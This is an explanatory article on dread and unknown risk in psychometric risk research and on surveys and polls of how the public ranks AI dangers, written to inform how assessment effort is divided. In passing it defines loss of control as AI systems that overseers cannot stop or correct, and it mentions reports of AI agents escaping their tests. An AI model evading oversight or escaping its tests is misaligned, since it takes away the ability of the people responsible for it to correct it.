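# Dread, unknown risk and public perception in setting priorities among AI dangers

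## What are dread risk and unknown risk, and how are they measured?

Dread risk and unknown risk are the two dimensions that psychologists most often use to describe how people judge hazards. A hazard scores high on *dread risk* when people feel unable to control it, dread it, believe it could kill many people at once, expect its consequences to be fatal and think its risks and benefits are unfairly distributed. It scores high on *unknown risk* when its effects seem unobservable, new, poorly understood and slow to appear. The dimensions come from surveys that began in Oregon in the 1970s. They help explain why many people worried about nuclear power far more than its death toll would suggest, and worried much less about X-rays.

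No company or government institute has the resources to examine every danger of AI with equal care. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and laboratory time, while finding out whether it can run a convincing fraud requires other people and other tests. The *assessment effort* for an area is the staff, money, expert time and computing used to find out how dangerous AI systems are in that area. Dividing this effort among areas amounts to ranking the dangers, even if nobody writes the ranking down.

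The items in such a ranking are *risk domains*, classes of AI danger that planners treat as single units when they allot effort. Examples are biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and loss of control (AI systems acting in ways that the people responsible for them cannot stop or correct). The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice, and they affect how large each risk looks. Fraud looks large as one domain, but if planners split it into romance scams, fake invoices and cloned voices, each looks small beside a pandemic.

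One way to rank the domains is by *expected harm*, the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its harm (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …). For example, the Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from the 1970s, estimated that the worst credible nuclear accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it at about 2,000,000 to 1 in a year with 100 reactors running (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Rating the Risks*, 1979). That accident therefore adds about 0.0017 deaths a year to the expected harm of nuclear power, or about one death every 600 years. A hazard that kills one person every year has about 600 times the expected harm of that accident. Smaller accidents and later cancers add to the total for nuclear power.

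A *worst-case ranking* orders domains by the harm of their worst credible outcome, and uses probability only to decide which outcomes are credible. It ranks the reactor, at 3,300 deaths, far above the hazard that kills one person a year. The rule is most appealing where nobody can estimate probabilities well, which is common with AI, since there are no accident tables for loss of control. Its main weakness is that when a domain's worst outcome is close to the line between credible and incredible, a slight difference in two analysts' probabilities can lead one to put the domain at the top of the list and the other to leave it off.

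When researchers ask ordinary people how risky things are, the answers follow neither rule very closely.

### From accident statistics to rating scales

The research grew out of an attempt to work out how safe a technology has to be before society accepts it. The engineer Chauncey Starr took up this question in a 1969 article in *Science*, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had already reached a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics and economic data would reveal that balance. This method is called *revealed preferences*. Starr concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit, and that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

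In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen re-examined Starr's numbers to test whether the relationships were valid. The relationships also rest on the assumption that people would choose the risks they put up with, which may not hold if they don't know the risk or had no say in it.

Another way to study how people judge risks is to ask them. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including alcoholic beverages, bicycles, handguns, food coloring, nuclear power, vaccinations and X-rays. Their procedure became the model for what researchers now call the *psychometric paradigm*, in which people rate many hazards on many characteristics and researchers use statistics to reduce the ratings to a few dimensions.

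Researchers first choose the hazards, and the 1978 list was deliberately varied. Participants then make overall judgments. In 1978, some judged the risk of dying from each of the 30 items and others judged its benefit to society. Those judging risk put the items in order, gave the least risky a 10 and rated the rest against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. All participants then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. About half of these judgments were that the item should be safer. *How safe is safe enough?* reports little systematic relation between the items' perceived risks and benefits, which counts against the assumption that society has already traded the two off.

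Then participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered:

1. whether people take the risk on voluntarily;
2. whether death comes at once or later;
3. how precisely the people exposed know the risk;
4. how precisely science knows it;
5. whether skill or diligence can avert the harm;
6. whether the risk is new or old;
7. whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once;
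8. whether people have learned to live with it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction";
9. how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The seventh scale measures a hazard's capacity to kill or harm many people in one event, which later writers call *catastrophic potential*. Only the eighth scale measures dread in the everyday sense.

The researchers then average the participants' ratings of each hazard on each characteristic. This gives a table of 30 hazards by nine characteristics, which no longer shows where individual participants disagreed.

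### What factor analysis does to the table

Nine columns are hard to think about, and they overlap. People tend to call the same hazards involuntary and uncontrollable, so one rating partly predicts the other. *Factor analysis* uses this overlap to replace the nine columns with a few new ones, called factors. Each factor is a weighted mixture of the old columns, with weights chosen to preserve as much as possible of the differences between hazards. Similarly, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, a single "mathematics" score can replace both marks with little loss of information.

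A characteristic's *loading* on a factor is the correlation between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1. The square of the loading is the share of that characteristic's variation that the factor captures. The average of the squares across all nine characteristics is the share of the variation in the whole table that the factor captures. A computer calculates the loadings, but researchers choose each factor's name, such as "dread risk", by looking at which characteristics load heavily on it and deciding what they have in common.

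In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study as closely as they could, with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They reported the loadings from both studies. In the table below, a positive loading means that the factor rises toward the end of the scale named in the first column.

| Characteristic | Unknown risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 2013 |
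|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
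| Share of variance | 59% | 47% | 21% | 37% |

Two factors were enough in both years, accounting for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. But the 1978 columns do not look much like the definitions at the start of this section. The second factor mostly reflected whether a mishap kills, and Fischhoff and colleagues called it "Severity". Their first factor, "Technological Risk", included control and voluntariness, and even the dread scale loaded slightly more on it than on "Severity". Part of the difference comes from the choice of axes. An analyst can rotate the two axes together without losing information, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein did in 1979, but the table shows the unrotated axes. The rest came with later studies, which used more hazards and more scales.

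In the last step, each hazard gets a score on each factor and is plotted with dread risk on one axis and unknown risk on the other.

### Slovic's map of 81 hazards

The best-known version of the plot is in Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 *Science* paper that brought together a decade of this work. The plot places 81 hazards according to ratings on 18 characteristics, twice as many as in 1978. Slovic defined dread risk by perceived lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an inequitable distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covered hazards that people judged unobservable, unknown, new and delayed in their harm. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on the characteristics that make up dread risk. Chemical technologies scored especially high on unknown risk, and bicycles scored low on both. Several studies also found a third factor,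 the number of people exposed to the hazard, which plots usually omit because they have only two dimensions.

Slovic's main result concerned what the map predicts. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it, the more they wanted its risk brought down, and the more they wanted strict regulation to bring it down. Dread did this better than the unknown dimension. For anyone setting priorities, this is the finding that gives the whole subject its point, because a wish for strict regulation is a wish about where public effort should go. (Slovic also tied a hazard's place on the map to how much alarm an accident sets off, and researchers have since put AI on similar scales.)

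Experts ranked the risks differently from laypeople. In the rankings of the 30 original items that Slovic printed, League of Women Voters members and college students both put nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a group of business and professional people, put it eighth, and the risk-assessment experts put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, higher than the students (17th), the League members (22nd) and the Active Club (24th) did.

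Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, so comparing how people judge them helps show what else affects risk judgments. In the later ratings by Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants, the two are almost level on scientific knowledge, at 2.5 for nuclear power and 2.3 for X-rays on a scale where 1 means that scientists know the risk precisely. They differ much more on the catastrophic scale, where nuclear power scores 6.0 and X-rays 2.0, and on the dread scale, where nuclear power scores 5.3 and X-rays 2.5.

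Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared experts' and lay people's risk ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings tracked the deaths so closely that they seemed to treat risk as synonymous with annual fatalities. Lay ratings tracked the deaths only moderately. Yet when researchers asked lay people directly for annual deaths, Slovic reported, their estimates were somewhat like the technical ones. Lay people knew the death tolls well enough, but they rated risk using a broader conception of it, which Slovic thought was richer than the experts'.

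The potential for disaster explained why people judged nuclear power riskier than their estimates of deaths in an average year would suggest. The researchers asked people how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average year, and multiplied the answer by their average-year estimate. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The government's figure for the worst credible accident was 3,300 prompt deaths, so the factual disagreement was about disastrous years rather than ordinary ones. Disaster potential could not explain the risk judgments for the whole list, since most of the 30 items have little of it. *Rating the Risks* reports that adding ratings of dread and lethality to the two death estimates made the League members' and students' risk judgments almost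 perfectly predictable. The experts' judgments had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

That is a strong result, perhaps suspiciously strong.

### Do the averages flatter the result?

Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is a judgment everyone shares plus personal noise. Averaging over 76 people keeps the shared judgment and shrinks independent noise to roughly a ninth of its size. Correlations between averaged ratings will then be much higher than correlations within any one person's ratings, so dread will seem to predict perceived risk more closely than it does for any individual.

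Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, made this charge repeatedly. He wrote in 1996 that the model's high explanatory power "is really mostly a function of aggregation". Studies that skipped the averaging, collected by Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, support the charge. Sjöberg's own study used nine psychometric scales to predict how risky people thought each of 36 hazards was, and explained 22% of the variance on average. Another group's study explained 29%, with a low of 14% for nuclear weapons. When Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed their own data this way in 1986, the correlation between dread and riskiness fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19.

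But Willis and colleagues noticed that these studies had changed two things at once. They had stopped averaging, and they had switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. The original method tests whether people see the hazards they dread more as riskier. The critics took one hazard at a time, such as nuclear weapons, and tested whether people who dread it more also rate it as riskier. The first relationship can be strong even when the second is weak. Nearly everybody's dread of nuclear weapons is presumably high, so there may be little difference between people to explain.

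The fair test uses individual ratings instead of averages but still compares hazards. Willis and colleagues found very few studies that had done this. In the most useful one, from 1988, Nancy Kraus and Slovic gave 96 people descriptions of 32 hazards in terms of seven characteristics. The characteristics explained between 92% and 96% of the variance in riskiness when the data were averaged, and a median of 69% when each person was analyzed separately. The 69% is probably higher than it would be for named hazards, because the descriptions left out the names and participants had little but the characteristics to go on. Willis and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 30 lay people each rated 34 ecological hazards on 17 attributes. Explanatory power fell without averaging, but by much less than the critics' studies had suggested. Two later papers support this result. *Accounting for variation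 in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) agrees that averaging inflates the relationships, and that earlier tests had confused the effect of removing it with the effect of no longer comparing hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) finds the classic factors more informative about individuals than researchers had previously thought.

Ranking AI risk domains means comparing hazards, so the comparison between hazards is the relevant one. The finding holds there in a weaker form, as a statement about people in general. In Kraus and Slovic's data, the figure for individual participants ranged from 27% to 98%, so the characteristics barely describe some people's sense of risk, which an average does not show.

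Sjöberg's second complaint is harder to answer. Supporters of the paradigm often say it has been replicated many times. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg replied that almost all of those studies used the same misleading method, so the number of replications has no bearing on whether the method is valid. If people object to a technology for a reason that none of the scales measure, factor analysis cannot reveal it. Sjöberg thought there was such a reason, which he called "Tampering with Nature", and in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) he listed it among the things missing from the standard model. Two studies, one of nuclear waste and one of a Chernobyl-type accident, included his measure of it, a factor for unnatural and immoral risk, alongside the usual three. Even then, the four factors explained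 only 28% and 20% of the differences between people, respectively.

### Is dread an emotion?

The scales give little support for treating a high dread score as a sign that emotion has taken over, though the word "dread" suggests fear and much writing on the subject interprets the score that way. Catastrophic potential and fatality are beliefs about what a hazard does, and a person can hold them calmly.

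In *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis in security science, Griffiths (2015) tested whether dread mainly reflects emotion or judged severity. Some of the 1,838 respondents, from 28 countries, answered a neutrally worded questionnaire on the dread characteristics, while others answered an emotionally loaded version. If dread were mainly a feeling, the loaded wording should have raised all the ratings. It mainly affected two, personal control and voluntary choice. Ratings of how severe the consequences would be did not change, and severity accounted for most of the dread factor. Griffiths concluded that the factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor concerned with control and choice.

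One thesis does not settle this. Loaded wording in a questionnaire stirs up feeling only mildly, and actual alarm might well change judgments of severity too. Still, if Griffiths is even partly right, a dread score is more closely related to expected harm than it looks. It would be largely a lay estimate of the harm, h, that leaves out the probability, p, and mixes in some resentment about control. An analyst could check the harm estimate like any other, but better data on fatalities would not remove the resentment.

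### Do the factors hold still?

Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the 30 items by perceived risk in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, although the new sample was more diverse and its members agreed less with one another. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 on unknown risk, though it was still extreme on dread.

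Other results carried over less well, including one that bears on Slovic's finding about regulation. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.75 in one group of participants and 0.66 in the other. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average they thought the present level of that risk was about acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber did not ask about regulation as such, and their sample was small, so this does not overturn the older result. It does mean that a survey of how risky people think something is has not also measured whether they want something done about it.

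In the 2013 data, a higher dread score went with higher perceived risk, but a higher unknown score went with *lower* perceived risk, by about the same amount. This may reflect which items were on the list. The items whose risks people thought least known to those exposed were food coloring and food preservatives, which hardly anybody considers deadly, while smoking and handguns are both familiar and lethal. With another list, a higher unknown score might go with higher perceived risk. Finding out whether AI seems risky because it is unfamiliar therefore requires ratings of AI itself, not just of the 30 items from 1978.

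The factors that emerge depend on the list of attributes, as studies that changed the list show. Willis and colleagues started from 39 attributes of ecological hazards, had 125 lay people rate 83 hazards on subsets of these attributes, and found six factors: ecological impacts, human impacts, human benefits, aesthetic impacts, scientific understanding and controllability. No single dread factor appeared, and controllability was a separate factor. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, used a list closer to the original. They had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, including nine new ones that reflected contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news. Dread risk and unknown risk both reappeared in the averaged data, but support for them in the individual data was modest.

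Sokolowska and Rey also had every participant rate both risks and benefits, whereas the 1978 study assigned the two tasks to separate groups. In the individual ratings, risk and benefit were strongly negatively correlated. *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (Frank, 2022), a preregistered master's thesis, also found negative correlations for most single items, including −0.46 for handguns and −0.62 for COVID-19 vaccines. The 1978 and 2013 studies had found no such relation across their 30 items. A person's risk rating may therefore partly reflect whether they like the technology, which the early studies were poorly designed to show.

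The newest test, *Public health crisis as a stress test* (*Journal of Risk Research*, 2026), analyzes each hazard separately. It uses surveys of the US public that applied the nine standard measures to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together on the dread dimension in all four cases, and "unknown to the public" grouped with "unknown to scientists". Lack of control and involuntary exposure were less consistent, forming a third factor in two of the four cases.

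Some of this may come from the change of question that Willis and colleagues described, since different people's ratings of one disease need not vary in the same way as ratings of thirty technologies. But control and choice also seem to be a less stable part of dread risk, because they loaded only weakly on it in 1978 and heavily in 2013, and they responded most to emotional wording in Griffiths's experiment. If a survey of AI dangers includes them in a single dread score, a danger that people think would kill millions could score the same as one that they mainly resent having no say in.

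## How much do people dread AI, and which AI dangers worry them most?

Writers on risk tend to assume that people dread AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI and to road safety, calls AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". The best available ratings show that people do see AI as novel but dread it only moderately. Polls, which use simpler questions, show widespread worry, including worry that AI could end humanity.

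### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the largest set of psychometric ratings so far, the Basel Risk Norms. The norms cover 1,004 sources of risk, including "artificial intelligence", compared with 30 in the 1978 study. One sample of 1,506 people judged how risky the items were on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people rated them on nine characteristics very close to those in the 1978 study. Each person saw only part of the list, so about 150 people judged the riskiness of any one item and about 47 rated its characteristics. The researchers finished in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the norms provide a baseline from before most people had used a chatbot.

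The nine characteristics predicted 82% of the variation in average perceived risk across the 1,004 items. Most of this came from a single dimension, which drew heavily on dread and fatality and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. There was no clear unknown-risk dimension, because the scales for newness and for how well people know the risk belonged at least as much to the main dimension as to the second. A statistical model that used only the words people associate with each item predicted 75% of the variation, and adding it to the nine characteristics raised the figure from 82% to 91%. This gives some support to Sjöberg's criticism that the standard scales leave things out.

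Hussain and colleagues analyze the list as a whole and do not discuss AI's scores. The most useful study of those is *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, by Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025). In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Participants first judged how risky each hazard was overall, then rated it on five dread items (control, number of people exposed, terror, fatality and voluntariness) and four unknown-risk items (delay, newness, whether workers know the risk and whether experts do). The table gives the average scores.

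| Hazard | Overall riskiness | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI has the highest unknown-risk score of the seven hazards, by almost a point. Carbone and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their pattern of answers, and all four rated AI the most unknown. Even the group that rated its own security expertise highest gave AI 4.07 for unknown risk, compared with 1.98 for phishing. AI ranked fourth on dread. The researchers place it in the high-dread corner of their map, but its dread score of 4.39 is not far above the midpoint of the seven-point scale.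 Participants thought only internet browsing was less risky overall than AI.

People who dreaded generative AI more also rated it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards, but people who found it more unknown did not (−0.05). These correlations compare people rather than hazards, but they fit the 2013 replication of the classic study, in which unfamiliar hazards did not seem riskier either. If the pattern is general, people who fear AI do not fear it because it is new.

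I would not lean on AI's low riskiness score.

 The researchers told participants that generative AI produces images, texts and videos like those made by humans, and gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. They described malware, phishing and theft as attacks. Participants were therefore comparing a tool with crimes, and the three lowest riskiness scores all went to things people choose to do. The dread items also left out catastrophic potential, since they asked how many people are exposed to a hazard and not whether it could kill many at once. (Laus Informatica, an IT company that employs one of the authors, paid for the study.)

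### Risks and benefits of AI uses

*Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of 1,100 people in Germany. It used 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall.

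Brauner and colleagues converted the averages to a scale from −100% to +100%. Perceived risk averaged +34.7%, benefit −5.2% and overall evaluation −19.7%, so participants typically saw the statements as risky, not especially useful and somewhat bad. The highest risk scores were for criminals misusing AI (+68.4%), AI supervising people's private lives (+67.1%) and AI determining warfare (+66.4%). Participants saw the least risk in AI being humorous (−22.5%).

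Perceived risk lowered the overall evaluation of a statement (β = −0.490), and perceived benefit raised it by more (β = +0.672). Each coefficient is the change in the evaluation when one rating rises by one unit and the other stays fixed. Together the two ratings accounted for 96.5% of the variation, though this figure is again for averages. Gabbiadini (2024) also found that perceived social risk and social value have opposite effects on opinion of AI.

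Brauner told Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, that stressing tangible benefits may do more for public acceptance of AI than trying to reduce its risks, and called the finding controversial. The finding concerns acceptance, and a use of AI can be both popular and dangerous, so someone ranking dangers should use the risk ratings, not the overall evaluations.

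People's ratings of how likely a development was did not correlate significantly with their ratings of how risky (0.15) or how good (0.05) it was. This does not show that they ignore probability, since a sensible person can call AI-run warfare terrible whether or not they expect it. An analyst would have to combine the risk and likelihood ratings to approximate a lay estimate of expected harm. Criminal misuse would then rank at or near the top, because it had the highest risk score and the second-highest likelihood score (+67.7%), just behind self-driving cars.

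None of these studies compares AI dangers on dread, and there appears to be no published study in which people rate separate AI risk domains on the full set of dread characteristics. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) comes closest, but its participants rated their concern about 12 domains, including job displacement and misinformation, on a single scale from 1 to 5. Such a study would be cheap, since the 1978 researchers needed only 76 people and a questionnaire. Until someone runs it, claims about how much people dread an AI-assisted pandemic rest largely on people's views of pandemics in general.

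### What people say when pollsters name a danger

Pollsters ask about particular AI dangers, but they do not measure dread risk. Their questions measure at least three different things. *Rated worry* is how concerned people say they are when a pollster names a danger. *Unprompted salience* is whether the danger comes to mind when nobody has mentioned it. The third is willingness to do something about the danger, or to give something up to reduce it. A danger can score high on one of these and low on another.

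Polls show that worry about AI is high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of US adults were concerned about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it could potentially happen, so the 38% is probably the better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

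This worry now differs between liberals and conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The psychometric account explains fear by a hazard's characteristics, but AI is the same hazard for both groups. Liberals and conservatives may have come to see it differently, or they may trust different people to manage it. In either case, a national average hides the split.

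When asked to choose, people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI causing harm on its own. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33% about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Similarly, criminal misuse had the highest risk score in the German survey. A simple reading of dread risk would predict the opposite, since an AI system that nobody can stop seems less controllable than human misuse. Perhaps respondents chose misuse because they thought it was more likely. The answers don't show whether people fear large disasters more than everyday harm, because human misuse includes both engineered pandemics and fake invoices.

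Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in spring 2026. AI fears entered the top ten for the first time. AI "harming the political process" ranked third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh. Fears of AI harming the environment, replacing people at work and damaging personal relationships were all in the top 25. The two highest-ranked AI fears resemble older fears on the same list, of corrupt officials and financial collapse. They may rank high partly because people already worry about politics and the economy, and AI is the newest reason to do so.

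### How much the wording matters

Survey results differ on whether people worry more about catastrophe or everyday harm. The AlphaGalileo press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people in a university study were more alarmed by present risks than by apocalyptic ones. An Australian survey from early 2024 seemed to show the reverse.

That survey, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), came from the University of Queensland and the group Ready Research. They questioned 1,141 adults and adjusted the results to match the census. Of 14 possible harms, respondents were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high. When asked to pick three priorities for the Australian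 government, respondents most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

The leading items in both lists are very broad. Almost any AI failure is unsafe or untrustworthy, and "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" could include a serious cyberattack. Preventing extinction was a separate option on the list of priorities, and people chose it less often. As with the choice of risk domains, a broad item attracts votes that would otherwise be split among narrower ones. The 2024 results show that Australians wanted the government to prevent serious harm from AI, but they are weaker evidence that Australians ranked extinction above losing their jobs.

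The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the 2024 survey, and the effective altruism movement has long treated extinction from AI as a priority. A funder's interest can affect which questions researchers ask, though it does not make the answers false. One reader told the researchers at the time that the survey might have led people to express more concern than they felt. That is a fair worry about any survey that lists possible disasters before asking what the government should do. A member of the team replied, about the extinction estimates, that most people are not good at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%.

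The similar results from Quinnipiac do not settle the matter, because its interviewers also had to mention human survival to ask about it. Forced-choice questions help a little more, since they don't offer a single statement that people who tend to agree with the interviewer can accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports several from the 2025 round of SARA, which had 933 respondents. In one, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. In another, 72% said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. The article does not name a funder for this round.

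### What comes to mind unprompted

The best way to check how prompting affects answers is to ask about problems in general and see whether AI comes up. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report such a survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

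In the same period, most people expressed concern about specific effects of AI when asked, though few thought of AI as one of the main problems of the day. In the foundation's survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls. They suggest that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure, and the Chapman results are consistent with that.

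If about 60% of people are concerned about loss of control, and about the same share are concerned about relationships and about jobs, worry ratings give a planner almost no basis for ranking these dangers.

### What people would do or give up

To get past this, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This forced people to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call everything very important. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores about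 zero.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues say runaway AI came last because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate this danger to their own lives. The experiment did not test these explanations. The first fits the other findings less well, because weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and people in their focus groups kept returning to cases of children who had died. Personal relevance is the more convincing explanation.

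The test is a limited measure of action because nobody signed anything. One of the six themes had to come last even if all were persuasive, and each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its average, as happened with mental health. The authors also found that people who care about their jobs rarely connect that worry with politics and often think it is up to them to retrain, so even the winning theme may produce less action than its score implies. However, the authors are very unlikely to have wanted existential risk to lose, since they regard it as real and want the public to demand regulation.

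People give catastrophe more weight when asked about trade-offs. Noetel reports that 80% of Australians in the 2025 round of SARA would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

A rough calculation shows that these two answers need different explanations. Take a person with 40 years left to live who cares only about their own lifespan, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone at once. The delay removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, which adds 0.045 × 40 = 1.8 expected years of life, but it means going ten years without whatever advanced AI would add. Accepting the delay makes sense if advanced AI would improve each of those years by less than about 18%, which many people could reasonably believe. The second offer replaces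 40 expected years with 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, so someone who refuses it must be considering something besides their own expected lifespan. They may care about everyone else and future generations, doubt the benefits, or give extra weight to catastrophe as such. The survey results don't show which of these motives people had.

American poll questions also present safety as a tradeoff, though a vaguer one. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on September 20, in which 73% said that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would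 be bad. Asked what mattered more for the country, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose keeping a lead over other countries.

Slowing AI down is not a sacrifice for people who expect little from it, so these answers may not show that people are willing to make one. Only 11% in the Reuters poll said AI was having a positive impact on society, 53% in the Quinnipiac poll said it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and respondents to the German survey gave it low ratings for benefit. Support for strict standards may therefore reflect how little people value AI as well as how much they fear it, and it could weaken if the benefits became more obvious.

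### Have the 2026 polls overtaken the 2025 finding?

Trippenbach and colleagues claimed that few people think of AI as a major problem. Separately, they claimed that existential risk is the theme least likely to move the public.

The claim about attention is probably out of date, at least in the United States. In the Chapman survey, fears about AI's effect on politics and the economy ranked above climate change, while in June 2025 people had ranked AI below it. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because the surveys asked different questions and Chapman's respondents chose from a list. But 69% of respondents to the Reuters poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, which suggests the subject is not obscure. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 figure for how many people name AI as a concern without being prompted,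 which would settle the point.

The claim about existential risk still stands, mainly because nobody seems to have repeated the message test. Quinnipiac's 73% does not refute it, because around 60% of people were already concerned about loss of control in 2025, when existential risk came last in that test. People can rate their worry as high and still be weakly motivated by it. Americans' greater concern about misuse by humans, and the high rank of political and economic fears in the Chapman survey, suggest that nearer dangers still motivate people more. If motivation depends on personal relevance, though, a new message test might give a different result, because reports of AI agents escaping their tests could have made loss of control less abstract than it was in October 2025.

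Many people also support drastic action. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. It is unclear how much of this is new. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March, and the share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, which is within the margin of error.

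## How do incidents and news coverage change which AI dangers people fear?

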